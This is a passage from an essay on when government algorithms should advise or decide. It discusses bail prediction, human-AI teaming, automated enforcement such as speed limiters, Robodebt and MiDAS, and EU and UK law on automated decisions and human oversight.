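In an invented example, a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 fail to return to court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 110 fail to return. The researchers let the algorithm pick the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 to jail. If 45 of those 100 were among the people who failed to return, 90 failures remain among 800 releases, 18% fewer than the strict judge had with the same number of releases. The researchers know what each of these defendants did when free because the lenient judge released them all.

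In one simulation using real cases, the algorithm could reduce "crime" by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. It could do this while also reducing racial disparities. The researchers mostly used "crime" to mean failing to return to court, because New York law told judges to consider only that risk.

This is the strongest empirical argument for giving a machine a binding role. At the top of the range, about 400 of every 1,000 people whom the judges jailed could have waited for trial at home, with no more missed hearings than before, if the algorithm had decided instead. Using the algorithm only as advice may not help these people much, because Kentucky's judges were given risk scores and soon went back to detaining nearly as many people as before.

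The argument, however, depends on a simulation in which everyone follows the algorithm. Real judges might improve on the algorithm's choices by using information that the algorithm doesn't have, as in the example of the relatives. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested this by looking at what happened when judges overrode an algorithm, using methods that allow for the missing outcomes. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

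The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to use more relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking recent events. A court that made the algorithm binding on every judge would lose these gains. It could instead let judges overrule the algorithm only if their record justified it.

Checking whether an official is right to overrule the machine would take a lot of data. If a judge's overrides are right 60% of the time, a court would need to know the outcomes of about 200 of them to be fairly sure that she is doing better than chance. Because of selective labels, it can't count the cases where she chose jail, since no one sees what those defendants would have done if released. A busy bail judge might still reach 200 in a few years, but a Polish counsellor who changed only one or two profiles never would.

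### Do people and machines do better together?

A common argument for having AI only advise is that a person and a machine together will be more accurate than either alone. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in EU institutions, lists this among the assumptions about human oversight that need examining.

The broadest test is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. It pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses appeared in tasks that involved making decisions, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content. Working together improved results when people alone were better than the AI, but worsened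 them when the AI alone was better.

The result is less damaging to human involvement than it may sound. People with AI still did better on average than people without it, so a council would be foolish to refuse good advice. The result also compares people using AI with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, and an office can apply that standard only if it knows in advance which is better. The researchers knew the right answers in their experiments, but a job centre with selective labels usually doesn't know them.

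People and machines can also divide the cases, so that a person doesn't review every one. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, this worked better than sharing each case, though they estimate that people would add little to a newer model. The participants weren't officials, and fact-checks are easier to score than parole decisions. But the gain from human review probably shrinks as models improve, at least for questions that have a right answer.

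### Accurate about what?

All these comparisons need an outcome that counts as success. Someone has to choose that outcome before anyone can measure accuracy, and a more accurate system doesn't make the choice easier.

Suppose one defendant has a 20% risk of missing his hearing and a 1% risk of committing a violent offence. Another has an 8% risk of missing his hearing and a 5% risk of violence. The court has room to jail only one of them. An algorithm that predicts missed hearings would pick the first man and one that predicts violence would pick the second, though both could be perfectly accurate. A judge who jails the second man has overruled the algorithm for missed hearings, and researchers who count only missed hearings will record her decision as a mistake.

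Kleinberg and colleagues tested this objection by checking other outcomes, and found that violent crime could fall too. When one ranking does better on everything that people care about, the choice of target matters less. That still doesn't settle how many people a court should jail to prevent one offence. One version of their results uses the whole gain to reduce crime and another uses it to reduce the number of prisoners, and no prediction can determine which is better.

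In Poland the target mattered even more. The ministry gave priority to the second profile, people who had some difficulty finding work but looked promising. Even a perfect forecast of who would find a job couldn't have shown that these people should come before those in the third profile. A counsellor who moved a homeless man from the third profile to the second so that he could apply for a training course might have accepted the program's assessment that his chances were poor, and seen that as the reason to help him.

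## When may a machine enforce a rule?

Suppose the drought town's council has debated, passed and published its water quota, so nobody can complain that a machine made the rule. The town still has to get about 16,000 households to follow it. It could send inspectors or give some or all of the enforcement to the AI system.

### Detecting, penalising and preventing

*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) divides enforcement into three stages. Surveillance finds a possible breach, analysis establishes who committed it and whether they are guilty, and action carries out the penalty. A red-light camera system can photograph a car, look up its owner and post a ticket with no human help, or it can stop after the photograph. In Modesto, California, a police officer checked about 40 photographed cars every morning and threw out about 20% of them, for example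 because the picture was poor or a large vehicle hid the line. Without his check, about eight more drivers a day would have received a ticket on doubtful evidence.

A machine can also prevent a breach instead of punishing it. The American legal scholar Lessig argued in *Code v2* (2006) that software and physical design regulate people alongside law, social norms and prices. Christina Mulligan points out in *Perfect Enforcement Of Law* (2008) that iTunes embedded the buyer's personal information in every song it sold. That could help trace an illegal copy, but it didn't stop anyone from making one. A digital lock, by contrast, prevents copying, including copying that the law allows.

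Lazar, following Brownsword, calls this kind of prevention technological management. It changes what people can do about a rule as well as whether they break it. A driver with a speeding ticket can tell a judge why she was speeding, and the judge can ask whether the limit was lawful, but a driver whose car won't go any faster has no charge to contest. Stanford CIS (2010), Stanford's internet law centre, notes that this can bypass the separation of powers, because the executive has no breach to prosecute and the courts have no offence to review.

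### Three ways to slow a car

Speed assistance in cars allows a comparison because engineers have built systems that apply the same policy more or less forcefully. *Speed limit adherence and its effect on road safety and climate change* defines three of them. An advisory system tells the driver the limit and warns her when she exceeds it. A voluntary system acts on the engine and perhaps the brakes, but she can override it at any time. A mandatory system works the same way, except that she cannot override it.

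British researchers have twice estimated how many injury accidents each form would prevent if every vehicle had it. The first estimate is in *Intelligent Speed Adaptation* (Carsten and Tate, 2005). The second, made after trials on real roads, is in *ISA-UK Intelligent Speed Adaptation* (Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues, 2008).

| Form | What happens at the limit | Injury accidents prevented (2005 estimate) | Injury accidents prevented (2008 estimate) |
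|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The car warns the driver | 10% | 3% |
| Voluntary | The car holds back unless the driver overrides it | 10% | 12% |
| Mandatory | The car can't go faster | 20% | 29% |

Both estimates are model predictions, not accident counts, and they differ on how much a warning helps. Allowing an override gives up half of the mandatory system's benefit by the older estimate and nearly three fifths by the newer one, so someone who cares only about injuries should want the mandatory form.

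Carsten and Tate also considered a mandatory system that adjusts the limit to traffic and weather. It would prevent 59% of fatal accidents, compared with 37% for the simple mandatory version. But somebody has to decide what speed is safe in fog. If the car decides, it is no longer enforcing a limit that people set. A road authority could avoid this by publishing the limits for fog, ice and heavy traffic in advance, so that the car only has to detect the conditions.

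The European Union chose a weak form of speed control. Its General Safety Regulation has required speed assistance in new models since July 2022 and in every new car since July 2024. Carmakers may use a warning sound, a vibration, a pedal that pushes back or automatic slowing. They must install the system, but drivers can always override it by pressing the accelerator, and can switch it off until they next start the car. By the 2008 estimates, a fleet of cars that only warned drivers would prevent about a tenth as many injury accidents as a fleet that couldn't speed. Most cars on European roads in 2026 are older than the requirement, so national accident figures can't yet show its full effect.

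Besides pleasing motorists, the override lets them correct a mistake at once. Hartzog and colleagues imagine a car that crawls along a freeway at 15 miles an hour because a repair crew forgot to take down an electronic sign. Without an override, the driver and everyone behind her would have to wait for the road authority to fix the problem.

The British trials, in which drivers could override the system, give some evidence against the fear that drivers who are made to comply will stop caring about the rule. In World Highways' *Analysing intelligent speed adaptation benefits*, Carsten reports that drivers were mildly dissatisfied at first, came to like the system, and liked it most after the researchers had removed it. Their intention to speed fell while they had it and stayed lower afterwards. The British project's *Implementation Scenarios* estimated that the technology's benefits would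 be 1.8 to 3 times its costs if the market drove its spread, and 2.8 to 4.8 times if the authorities did.

A government can also reserve a stricter form of machine enforcement for particular people. Under a Virginia law that took effect in July 2026, courts can order speed limiters for drivers convicted of reckless driving at more than 100 miles an hour. A judge therefore hears the driver's side before a machine limits her speed.

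### How many tickets for one drive?

A speed limit seems like the easiest rule to automate, since a car is either above it or not. In a 2013 study with Lisa Shay as lead author, the four researchers who later wrote the article on inefficient enforcement tested this. They recorded data from a Toyota Prius on an hour-long commute and gave it to 52 programmers, along with the route's speed limits. Each programmer independently wrote software to issue mock tickets.

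According to the Uehiro blog's *Strict-ish liability?*, the results ranged from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Hartzog and colleagues report a high of more than 500 tickets for the single trip. On a typical day, a driver on that route would have met at most two police cars.

The programmers had to answer questions that the traffic law leaves open, because lawmakers expected a police officer to catch a speeding car once. Suppose four programs apply the same speed limit to a car that exceeds it on three stretches of road, for four, four and two minutes, by at most 2, 3 and 7 miles an hour. A sensor that takes a reading every second records 600 violations. The first program treats each reading as an offence and issues 600 tickets. The second treats each stretch as an offence and issues three. The other two also count stretches, but one allows a tolerance of 5 miles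 an hour and issues one ticket, while the other allows 10 and issues none.

Some of the programmers had instructions to implement the letter of the law. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that others worked from a written specification that an attorney and a computer scientist had reviewed. Even a careful driver could have collected tickets under the strictest programs, because the car exceeded the speed limit on hills when the cruise control was set to the limit. The researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own software. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that all of them said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exemption for herself.

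Even coders with legal training translate the same law differently. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes how three experienced coders separately translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act into formal logic. They chose identical terms at most 10% of the time. None of their rules matched exactly, and only about 3% matched in meaning. According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), the coders diverged unless they first agreed on key terms. Such differences can affect who governs a country. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) found that different implementations of Italy's electoral law give different results from the same 2022 votes.

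A legislature that passes a rule written for human officers still has to decide how a machine should apply it. Counting each second of speeding as a separate offence can multiply the penalty by hundreds, so lawmakers should make that decision. The drought town's quota also leaves open whether the system counts by the day or the week, what happens when a guest stays, and whether a burst pipe counts as use. If the supplier's engineers settle these points, they make part of the rule. The council could keep that power by voting on a set of worked cases as well as the text, and requiring the software to reproduce them. This won't work for every rule. Australian commentators cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observe that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code, while a provision that calls for judgement needs a person.

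### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was a much larger failure than the mock tickets. It began as a pilot in 2015 and ran in full from 2016 to 2019. The government wanted to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their income, so its program compared the income people declared each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If the program had no better information, it spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights.

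In an invented example, a student earns A$26,000 from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year. She then loses her job and receives benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no earnings. The program divides A$26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights, attributes A$1,000 to each, and calculates that she failed to report A$13,000 while on benefits.

Before the scheme, staff looked into such discrepancies themselves and sent out about 20,000 queries a year. The program could send that many in a week. It also left people to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. In early 2017, the department acknowledged that about one in five people who received an initial letter were found to owe nothing after they explained the discrepancy. That figure leaves out any errors in the debts of the many people who couldn't find their records or simply paid.

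In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023, and found that government lawyers had warned about the averaging as early as 2014. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

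### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013 to detect fraud. *The Automated State* (2024) cites it among notorious failures of government automation, alongside the Dutch benefits scandal. When the system found a mismatch between a claimant's records and an employer's, it sent the claimant an online questionnaire. Many people no longer checked their accounts because they had stopped claiming benefits. The system could find anyone who didn't reply within ten days guilty of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

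The agency later reviewed its fraud findings up to August 2015. The computer had made 40,195 of them alone, and 85% of these were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings were false. The state refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed victims to seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

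### Was it the machine or the policy?

Few of these errors were mistakes of calculation. Robodebt did make some, since it could count the same wages twice if an employer's name was recorded in two different ways. But it divided yearly incomes by 26 correctly. The mistake was officials' decision to treat the resulting average as evidence of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. Officials also chose to reverse the burden of proof and to go ahead despite legal doubts. Clerks using the same method by hand could have issued the same unlawful debts.

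MiDAS made a similar inference by spreading a claimant's wages for a quarter evenly over its weeks. Its rules also treated a mismatch, or a claimant's failure to reply, as proof of intent. Fraud requires an intent to deceive, which can't be established from a wage record. Cases that staff handled had about half the error rate of those handled without them, though the comparison is rough because the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. Even with staff involved, 44% of the accusations were wrong, which suggests that the policy was also at fault and that adding staff wouldn't have fixed it.

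A computer can work correctly and still enforce a rule that nobody in authority chose. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) reports that programmers of American benefits systems wrote incorrect rules into the software, more often by mistake or inattention than on purpose. The systems then cut people's benefits without explanation, and often kept no record that would show why.

Automation let the governments of Australia and Michigan raise many more debts than clerks could have. A clerk who telephones employers will soon notice that many of the supposed debtors owe nothing, and she can raise only so many debts before her supervisor hears about it. Automation removed that check in both places and left people who were often poor to find the mistakes one at a time. The automation was at fault as well as the policies, because a bad policy does much less harm when carrying it out takes effort.

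### Equal treatment and mercy

Human enforcement also has serious faults. List, Brandon and colleagues (2023), in *High-Frequency Location Data Show That Race Affects the Likelihood of Being Stopped*, used location data from Lyft drivers in Florida to measure their actual speeds. Drivers from racial minorities were 24% to 33% more likely to be cited for speeding than white drivers traveling at the same speed. A camera that tickets every car above a threshold doesn't treat drivers differently by race, but a city can still recreate the inequality by putting most of its cameras in certain districts.

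This equal treatment leaves no room for mercy. Police commonly ignore minor speeding, and Hartzog and colleagues point out that speeding may be justified when someone is rushing a patient to hospital. Thomas (2024) goes further and argues that the state has an obligation, which other reasons can outweigh, not to enforce all of its own law.

But people show mercy unevenly. *The value of remorse* (2011) surveyed American and Canadian drivers and found that those who reported apologising to the police had received lower fines. An apology may show that a driver will be more careful, but it may also show that she is good at talking to police officers. The discretion that lets officers lower a fine also leaves room for the bias that List and colleagues found.

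Lawmakers can keep part of this mercy by writing it into the rule. With a published tolerance of 5 miles an hour, every driver would get the leniency that some officers now show to some drivers. The tolerance wouldn't cover a driver rushing to hospital, and lawmakers can't list every good reason for speeding in advance, so someone has to be able to hear the driver's explanation and cancel the penalty.

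Legislatures should also review the size of a penalty when machines take over enforcement. If a town catches one speeding driver in 50 and fines her £100, speeding costs £2 on average. If cameras catch everyone and the fine stays the same, it costs £100. A legislature that chose £100 with police patrols in mind never decided to make speeding 50 times as expensive. Smith, Michael and Ehsani (2024) expect automated and private enforcement to increase enforcement of traffic law dramatically, so this problem will become more common.

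### Deterrence and error at scale

Automatic penalties change behaviour. In *Learning from Law Enforcement*, Dušek and Traxler (2020) followed more than a million cars through speed-camera records. After drivers received a ticket, their rate of speeding fell by a third and their rate of reoffending fell by 70%. Higher fines had little additional effect. This favours using machines to make penalties nearly certain over relying on harsh but rare punishments.

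The same reach also multiplies mistakes. Suppose human inspectors in the drought town visit 200 households a week and wrongly accuse 5% of them, or ten households. The AI system reads all 16,000 meters each week and wrongly accuses 0.1% of households, or 16. Its error rate is one-fiftieth of the inspectors', but it wrongly accuses six more households a week.

As enforcement reduces overuse, a larger share of accusations are false. If 160 households exceed the quota and 16 others are falsely accused, about one accusation in 11 is false. If enforcement then cuts overuse by 70%, to 48 households, and the 16 false accusations continue, one in four is false. Accuracy per meter would not reveal this change, so the town should track the share of penalised people who are innocent.

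Hartzog and colleagues propose a principle of conservation to address such dangers. When a government automates one stage of enforcement, it should deliberately keep inefficiency and human choice in another. For example, if cameras detect violations, people should review the photographs. An Iowa City ordinance kept officers heavily involved by allowing automatic traffic devices only if an officer was present, witnessed the violation and issued the ticket in person.

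The principle rightly treats enforcement as a chain of steps, but inefficiency is a clumsy safeguard because it can delay a harmful penalty or a needed appeal. Under Robodebt, the slow work of finding old payslips fell entirely on the accused. At the conference where Shay's team presented its experiment, the legal scholar Harry Surden drew a better lesson from automatic copyright takedowns, which sometimes remove lawful material. He said that appealing should be as easy as taking the material down.

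### Commitment and disobedience

A machine can also make a promise to enforce a rule more believable. Each household in the drought town has more reason to save water if it expects its neighbours to do the same. If councillors can excuse their friends, or give way to whoever complains loudest, people will expect cheating and may start to cheat too. A system that applies the quota to everyone, including the mayor, assures households that their neighbours will have to save water too.

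Perfect enforcement, which makes a rule impossible to break, does harm when the rule is wrong. Stanford CIS recalls Lessig's worry that it prevents people from disobeying a law out of conscience. Rosa Parks could never have got to the front of the bus, and the state would have deducted Henry David Thoreau's tax from his pay before he could refuse it. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who discussed perfect enforcement in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (2008), added that it may lock in mistakes and shift power from citizens to government. If a rule is enforced by fines instead, a protester can still break it openly, accept the penalty and argue her case in court.

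This objection is weaker for some rules than for others. Zittrain also observed that few people would choose to tolerate a murder if design could prevent it. Drunk drivers are rarely protesting against an unjust law, and they can hurt people before a debate about the law is settled. The objection is strongest when a rule is open to moral dispute and one breach does little harm, and segregated seating on a bus is the clearest example. A water quota in a drought comes closer to drunk driving, because each litre that one household takes leaves a litre less for the others. But the town has a real dispute over the market gardens, so the council shouldn't make it impossible for a gardener to defy the quota in public.

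The council can commit to the quota and still keep the power to change it. It may suspend or amend the quota for everyone by a public vote, but no councillor may quietly reopen a friend's valve.

### Conditions for enforcement by machine

These cases suggest five conditions that make automatic enforcement easier to justify.

A rule should be settled before a machine enforces it, including the details that software needs. Otherwise a person's penalty depends on who wrote the code, as Shay's programmers showed. Lawmakers should also settle the size of the penalty, taking into account that detection will be nearly certain.

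A machine should enforce a rule only when a sensor or record can establish the facts of the breach and the accused can check them. A car's speed meets this test, but a claimant's intent to defraud does not, nor does a fortnightly income that a program has inferred from annual income.

The effects of enforcement should be quickly reversible. Even taking money can do lasting harm, since a refund that arrives years later doesn't undo a bankruptcy. Where some harm is irreversible, a machine should at most restrict or warn, and leave anything stronger to a person.

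People should be able to appeal before the harm occurs, to someone with the power to stop it. This matters more as automation grows, because a system that handles everyone will be wrong about many people even if it is usually right.

Finally, the lawmaker must be able to withdraw the power. In Arlington, Texas, activists collected more than 11,000 signatures to force a vote on red-light cameras, and 59% of voters supported a ban. A government that can't operate without its enforcement system can't, in practice, withdraw the system's power. It may even come to need AI to check the system. Guenther warns in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* that when governments use AI to perfect compliance with the law, regulating AI comes to depend on AI too.

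Meeting one condition can partly make up for failing another. A speed warning hardly needs an appeal process, because the driver can ignore it. A system that makes a breach impossible needs to meet all five conditions, because it leaves nothing for a court to correct afterwards.

### The town's valves

The council's original plan was simple. The system would shut the valve of any household that exceeded its quota.

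| Condition | The original plan | A plan that does better |
|---|---|---|
| Settled rule | The council voted for the quota, but engineers decided how to treat guests, leaks and daily peaks | The council votes on these points and on worked test cases |
| Checkable facts | A meter measures use well, but the register of who lives in each home may be out of date | Households can see their readings and correct the register |
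| Reversible effects | The valve reopens in seconds, but a missed dialysis session or a house fire can't be undone | The valve slows the flow and never closes completely |
| Appeal before harm | The valve closes at once | The household gets two days' notice, and an appeal delays the restriction until an officer decides |
| Power to withdraw | The system stays until someone removes it | The power lapses after 150 days unless the council renews it, and staff can open every valve by hand |

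The original plan fails badly on reversibility and appeal, but its other faults are easier to fix. Under the revised plan, a household with a burst pipe would still waste some water during the two days' notice, so the system should alert the household to the leak immediately.

An override would help too, as it does in cars. Suppose each household could lift the restriction on one day a month and draw up to 300 extra litres, without asking permission or giving a reason. A family could then use more water when a child is sick or a grandmother visits. If every household used its full allowance, the town would use about 160,000 litres more each day, and the reservoir would last 146 days instead of 150. Residents could make up the difference by each saving another four litres a day. The override would work less well if the town sold it, because rich households would buy it for their lawns.

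Fines have the same weakness. They leave more room for protest than a restricted valve does, but a wealthy household can pay them and keep watering its lawn, and the reservoir empties just as fast. For ordinary homes, slowing the flow is therefore easier to defend than fining people, if the other safeguards are in place. At the market gardens, one hot week of restricted flow could kill a season's crop, so the system should report overuse to an inspector, who can visit the garden before anyone touches the valve.

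## Which laws and procedures keep a machine's role advisory?

A council can require an officer to make the final decision, but this achieves little if the officer always follows the machine. European judges have responded by treating some advice as a decision because of its effects. Newer laws in the UK and the EU are meant to ensure that the person has a real part in the decision. These rules mostly cover decisions about particular people, so councils and cabinets have to rely largely on their own procedures when a machine advises them on policy.

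### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

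The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) made it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on an answer a machine worked out, which the word "solely" seems to allow. Lawyers usually call it the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit agency whose scores were in dispute. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), it was the court's first chance to interpret the article.

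A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its partners made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to intervene, so OQ went to court. The German judges asked the EU court whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

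Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The EU judges read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan. SCHUFA calculated that probability automatically, which met the second condition. The third was harder to meet, because calculating a score is not the same as refusing a loan. But the German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Since the banks drew "strongly" on the score, producing it was a decision that significantly affected OQ.

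The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, organisations could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, because it would have decided nothing. The bank couldn't explain the score either, because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculates it.

On paper, the banks did have the right to decide, as SCHUFA said, but the judges looked at what usually followed a low score. In the terms Aghion and Tirole used for companies, the banks had formal authority over the loan, but much of the real authority lay in the score. If the drought town bought scores from a supplier to help decide water exemptions, and its officer refused nearly everyone with a low score, the supplier couldn't escape Article 22 by calling its product "decision support".

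The judgment is less clear about a council that runs the system itself and employs the officer who signs, because the SCHUFA case involved two separate organisations. A Dutch case partly addresses this situation. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, a report on workers' data rights, describes how four Uber drivers challenged the company for deactivating their accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that human involvement in such decisions was little more than symbolic.

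Neither court named a percentage at which advice becomes a decision. "Almost all cases" would cover an officer who departs from the system's advice once in 170 decisions, but it is unclear whether it would cover one who does so once in ten. The test also does not depend on whether people are right to follow the score, so a bank that follows an accurate score is in the same legal position as one that follows an inaccurate score out of laziness.

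That is reasonable, because the judgment lets the bank continue if whoever produces the score fits one of the three exceptions and provides the safeguards that go with it. The law therefore still allows a machine to decide under those conditions, but it removes most of the advantage of calling that machine an adviser.

### A right to an explanation

One of those safeguards is an explanation of the decision. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to IDPC, Malta's data protection authority. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the resulting judgment, states that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision.

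The customer can ask for the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, according to the judgment as quoted by datenschutz-notizen, a German data protection site. The judges held that a complicated formula isn't enough, and suggested that a firm could tell customers how far different data about them would have changed the result. A council that refused a household extra water might write that the system would have approved the request if the register had listed four residents instead of two.

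A firm can't withhold information from a customer simply by claiming a trade secret. As Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains, the information can go in closed proceedings to an authority or court, which then weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to know.

This right gives a council a reason to check its own system. To tell a dialysis patient which facts led to a refusal, an officer must first find them out, and the council must buy a system that can supply them. But the officer explains a refusal only after someone asks, so an applicant who accepts the decision never tests whether the officer understood it.

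### The law in late 2026

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the Commission's version of Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Replacing the prohibition with a list of permitted cases could matter even if both allowed the same decisions, because judges tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and the SCHUFA judgment relied on Article 22 being a prohibition in principle.

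In the Council of the EU, the member states' governments resisted the change. EDRi, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), welcomed the apparent removal of the new structure from the Council's first compromise. The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed that the second compromise kept the prohibition.

The second compromise still made one exception easier to use, because a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract without first proving that only a machine could make the decision. Banks and phone companies would benefit most. A town that allocates water under its legal powers would usually need a law authorising the automated decision.

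The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Daten-Omnibus* that the European Parliament was expected to agree its position in February 2027, and that any line could still change before the two sides reached a deal. Article 22 therefore still applied at the end of 2026 as the court had interpreted it.

Another part of the package could matter as much to people challenging a decision. According to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, researchers at the European Trade Union Institute warned that employers could refuse workers' requests for data to use as evidence in a dispute. A worker might then keep the right to challenge an automated decision but lose the easiest way to show that a machine had made it.

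The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with rules that have applied since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (automated evaluation of a person). If an officer signs 300 results a day without reading them, those decisions would probably count as solely automated.

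UK law defines a real human decision more explicitly than EU law does, but failing its test has milder consequences because the law requires such a decision less often. In most cases a British organisation may make a significant decision by machine alone if it informs the person and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, so they would protect the dialysis patient. Ministers can also specify by regulation which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful.

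Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with enough training, authority and support.

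These duties don't apply yet. The Council adopted an amending law on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Clubic's *EDRi : « On a l'impression que la Commission écoute davantage… »* reports that the law postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2027 and August 2028. The December 2027 date is for uses the Act lists, such as decisions on public benefits, and the August 2028 date is for AI built into regulated products.

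The AI Act also considers how a system affects decisions. A system on the Act's list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does only minor or preparatory work and doesn't materially influence the outcome, unless it profiles people. But the provider makes the first assessment before anyone has seen how officials will use the system. A provider could in good faith classify a summary as preparatory, and officials could later treat it as the answer.

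If the drought town were in the EU, these laws would cover some uses of its AI system much better than others.

| Use of the system | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 14, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores a household's request for extra water | Covered if the officer nearly always follows the score | Probably covered, as access to an essential public service |
| Chats with residents to influence a referendum | Not covered | Covered, as a system meant to influence a vote |
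| Recommends a weekly quota or a pipeline to the council | Probably not covered, because it singles nobody out | Probably not covered |

The last row contains the choices that affect the most people. If a cabinet adopted every budget its AI adviser proposed, nobody could challenge this under Article 22, however strongly the ministers relied on the advice. The 2024 guidelines on AI in parliaments from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, aren't binding. Constitutional law offers some protection. Albania's Constitutional Court held that a technological tool can't transfer a public power, but a cabinet that formally approves each proposal hasn't openly transferred any.

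Courts have good reason to be cautious here, because ministers have always relied on unelected advisers, and judges who ruled on how far ministers may rely on advice would be interfering in politics. A parliament could still apply the idea behind the SCHUFA judgment without involving the courts, by requiring the cabinet to report which recommendations it adopted unchanged and who had examined them.

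### Green's case against human oversight

Ben Green, an American researcher, thinks laws of this kind often make things worse. His experiments with Yiling Chen found that people follow risk scores selectively. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required that officials be free to override the system, and some called for meaningful human involvement.

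Green argues that all three approaches assume people can catch a system's mistakes, which he thinks they mostly can't. His more damaging objection is that requiring human review can lead governments to use bad systems they would otherwise have had to reject. If a system is too inaccurate or biased to decide alone, an agency can add a human reviewer and go ahead. The reviewer makes the system look safe without correcting it, and takes the blame when it fails.

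He proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the decision is suitable for an algorithm to influence. If the agency relied on human reviewers as a safeguard, it would need evidence that they can do the job. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and approve or reject it. Robodebt should have failed at the first step, because officials had legal advice against averaging people's incomes. The drought town could still use officers to review exemptions, but only after testing whether they could spot wrong decisions.

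One reply is that better conditions could make reviewers effective. Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and the right intentions. The Polish counsellors had the power to change a profile, but with about five minutes per interview they had little chance to learn the facts. Green could accept this argument and still ask for proof that a particular office meets the conditions.

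The institutional review Green favours may not work any better than oversight by individual officers. A council committee can approve a supplier's safety report as carelessly as an officer approves a score, and it judges the system only once, while the officer sees every case. An update may also change the system after the committee has approved it. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, recommends designing oversight on the assumption that the overseers may fail too. His principles include limited terms for overseers, collective decisions and public accountability.

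There are also reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. Susienka wants someone to recognise what a decision means for the patient, and Article 22 gives some people a chance to explain their side to a human. An officer could serve these purposes even while correcting few errors. But Green's objection still applies if the agency has told the public that the officer is there to catch mistakes.

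His proposal puts the burden of proof in the right place for consequential systems. It would be impractical for minor ones, since requiring a public hearing for every spreadsheet would stop a town from improving its services. It works best alongside checks on daily use, because approval before adoption can't reveal drift that begins two years later.

### Procedures that make people judge for themselves

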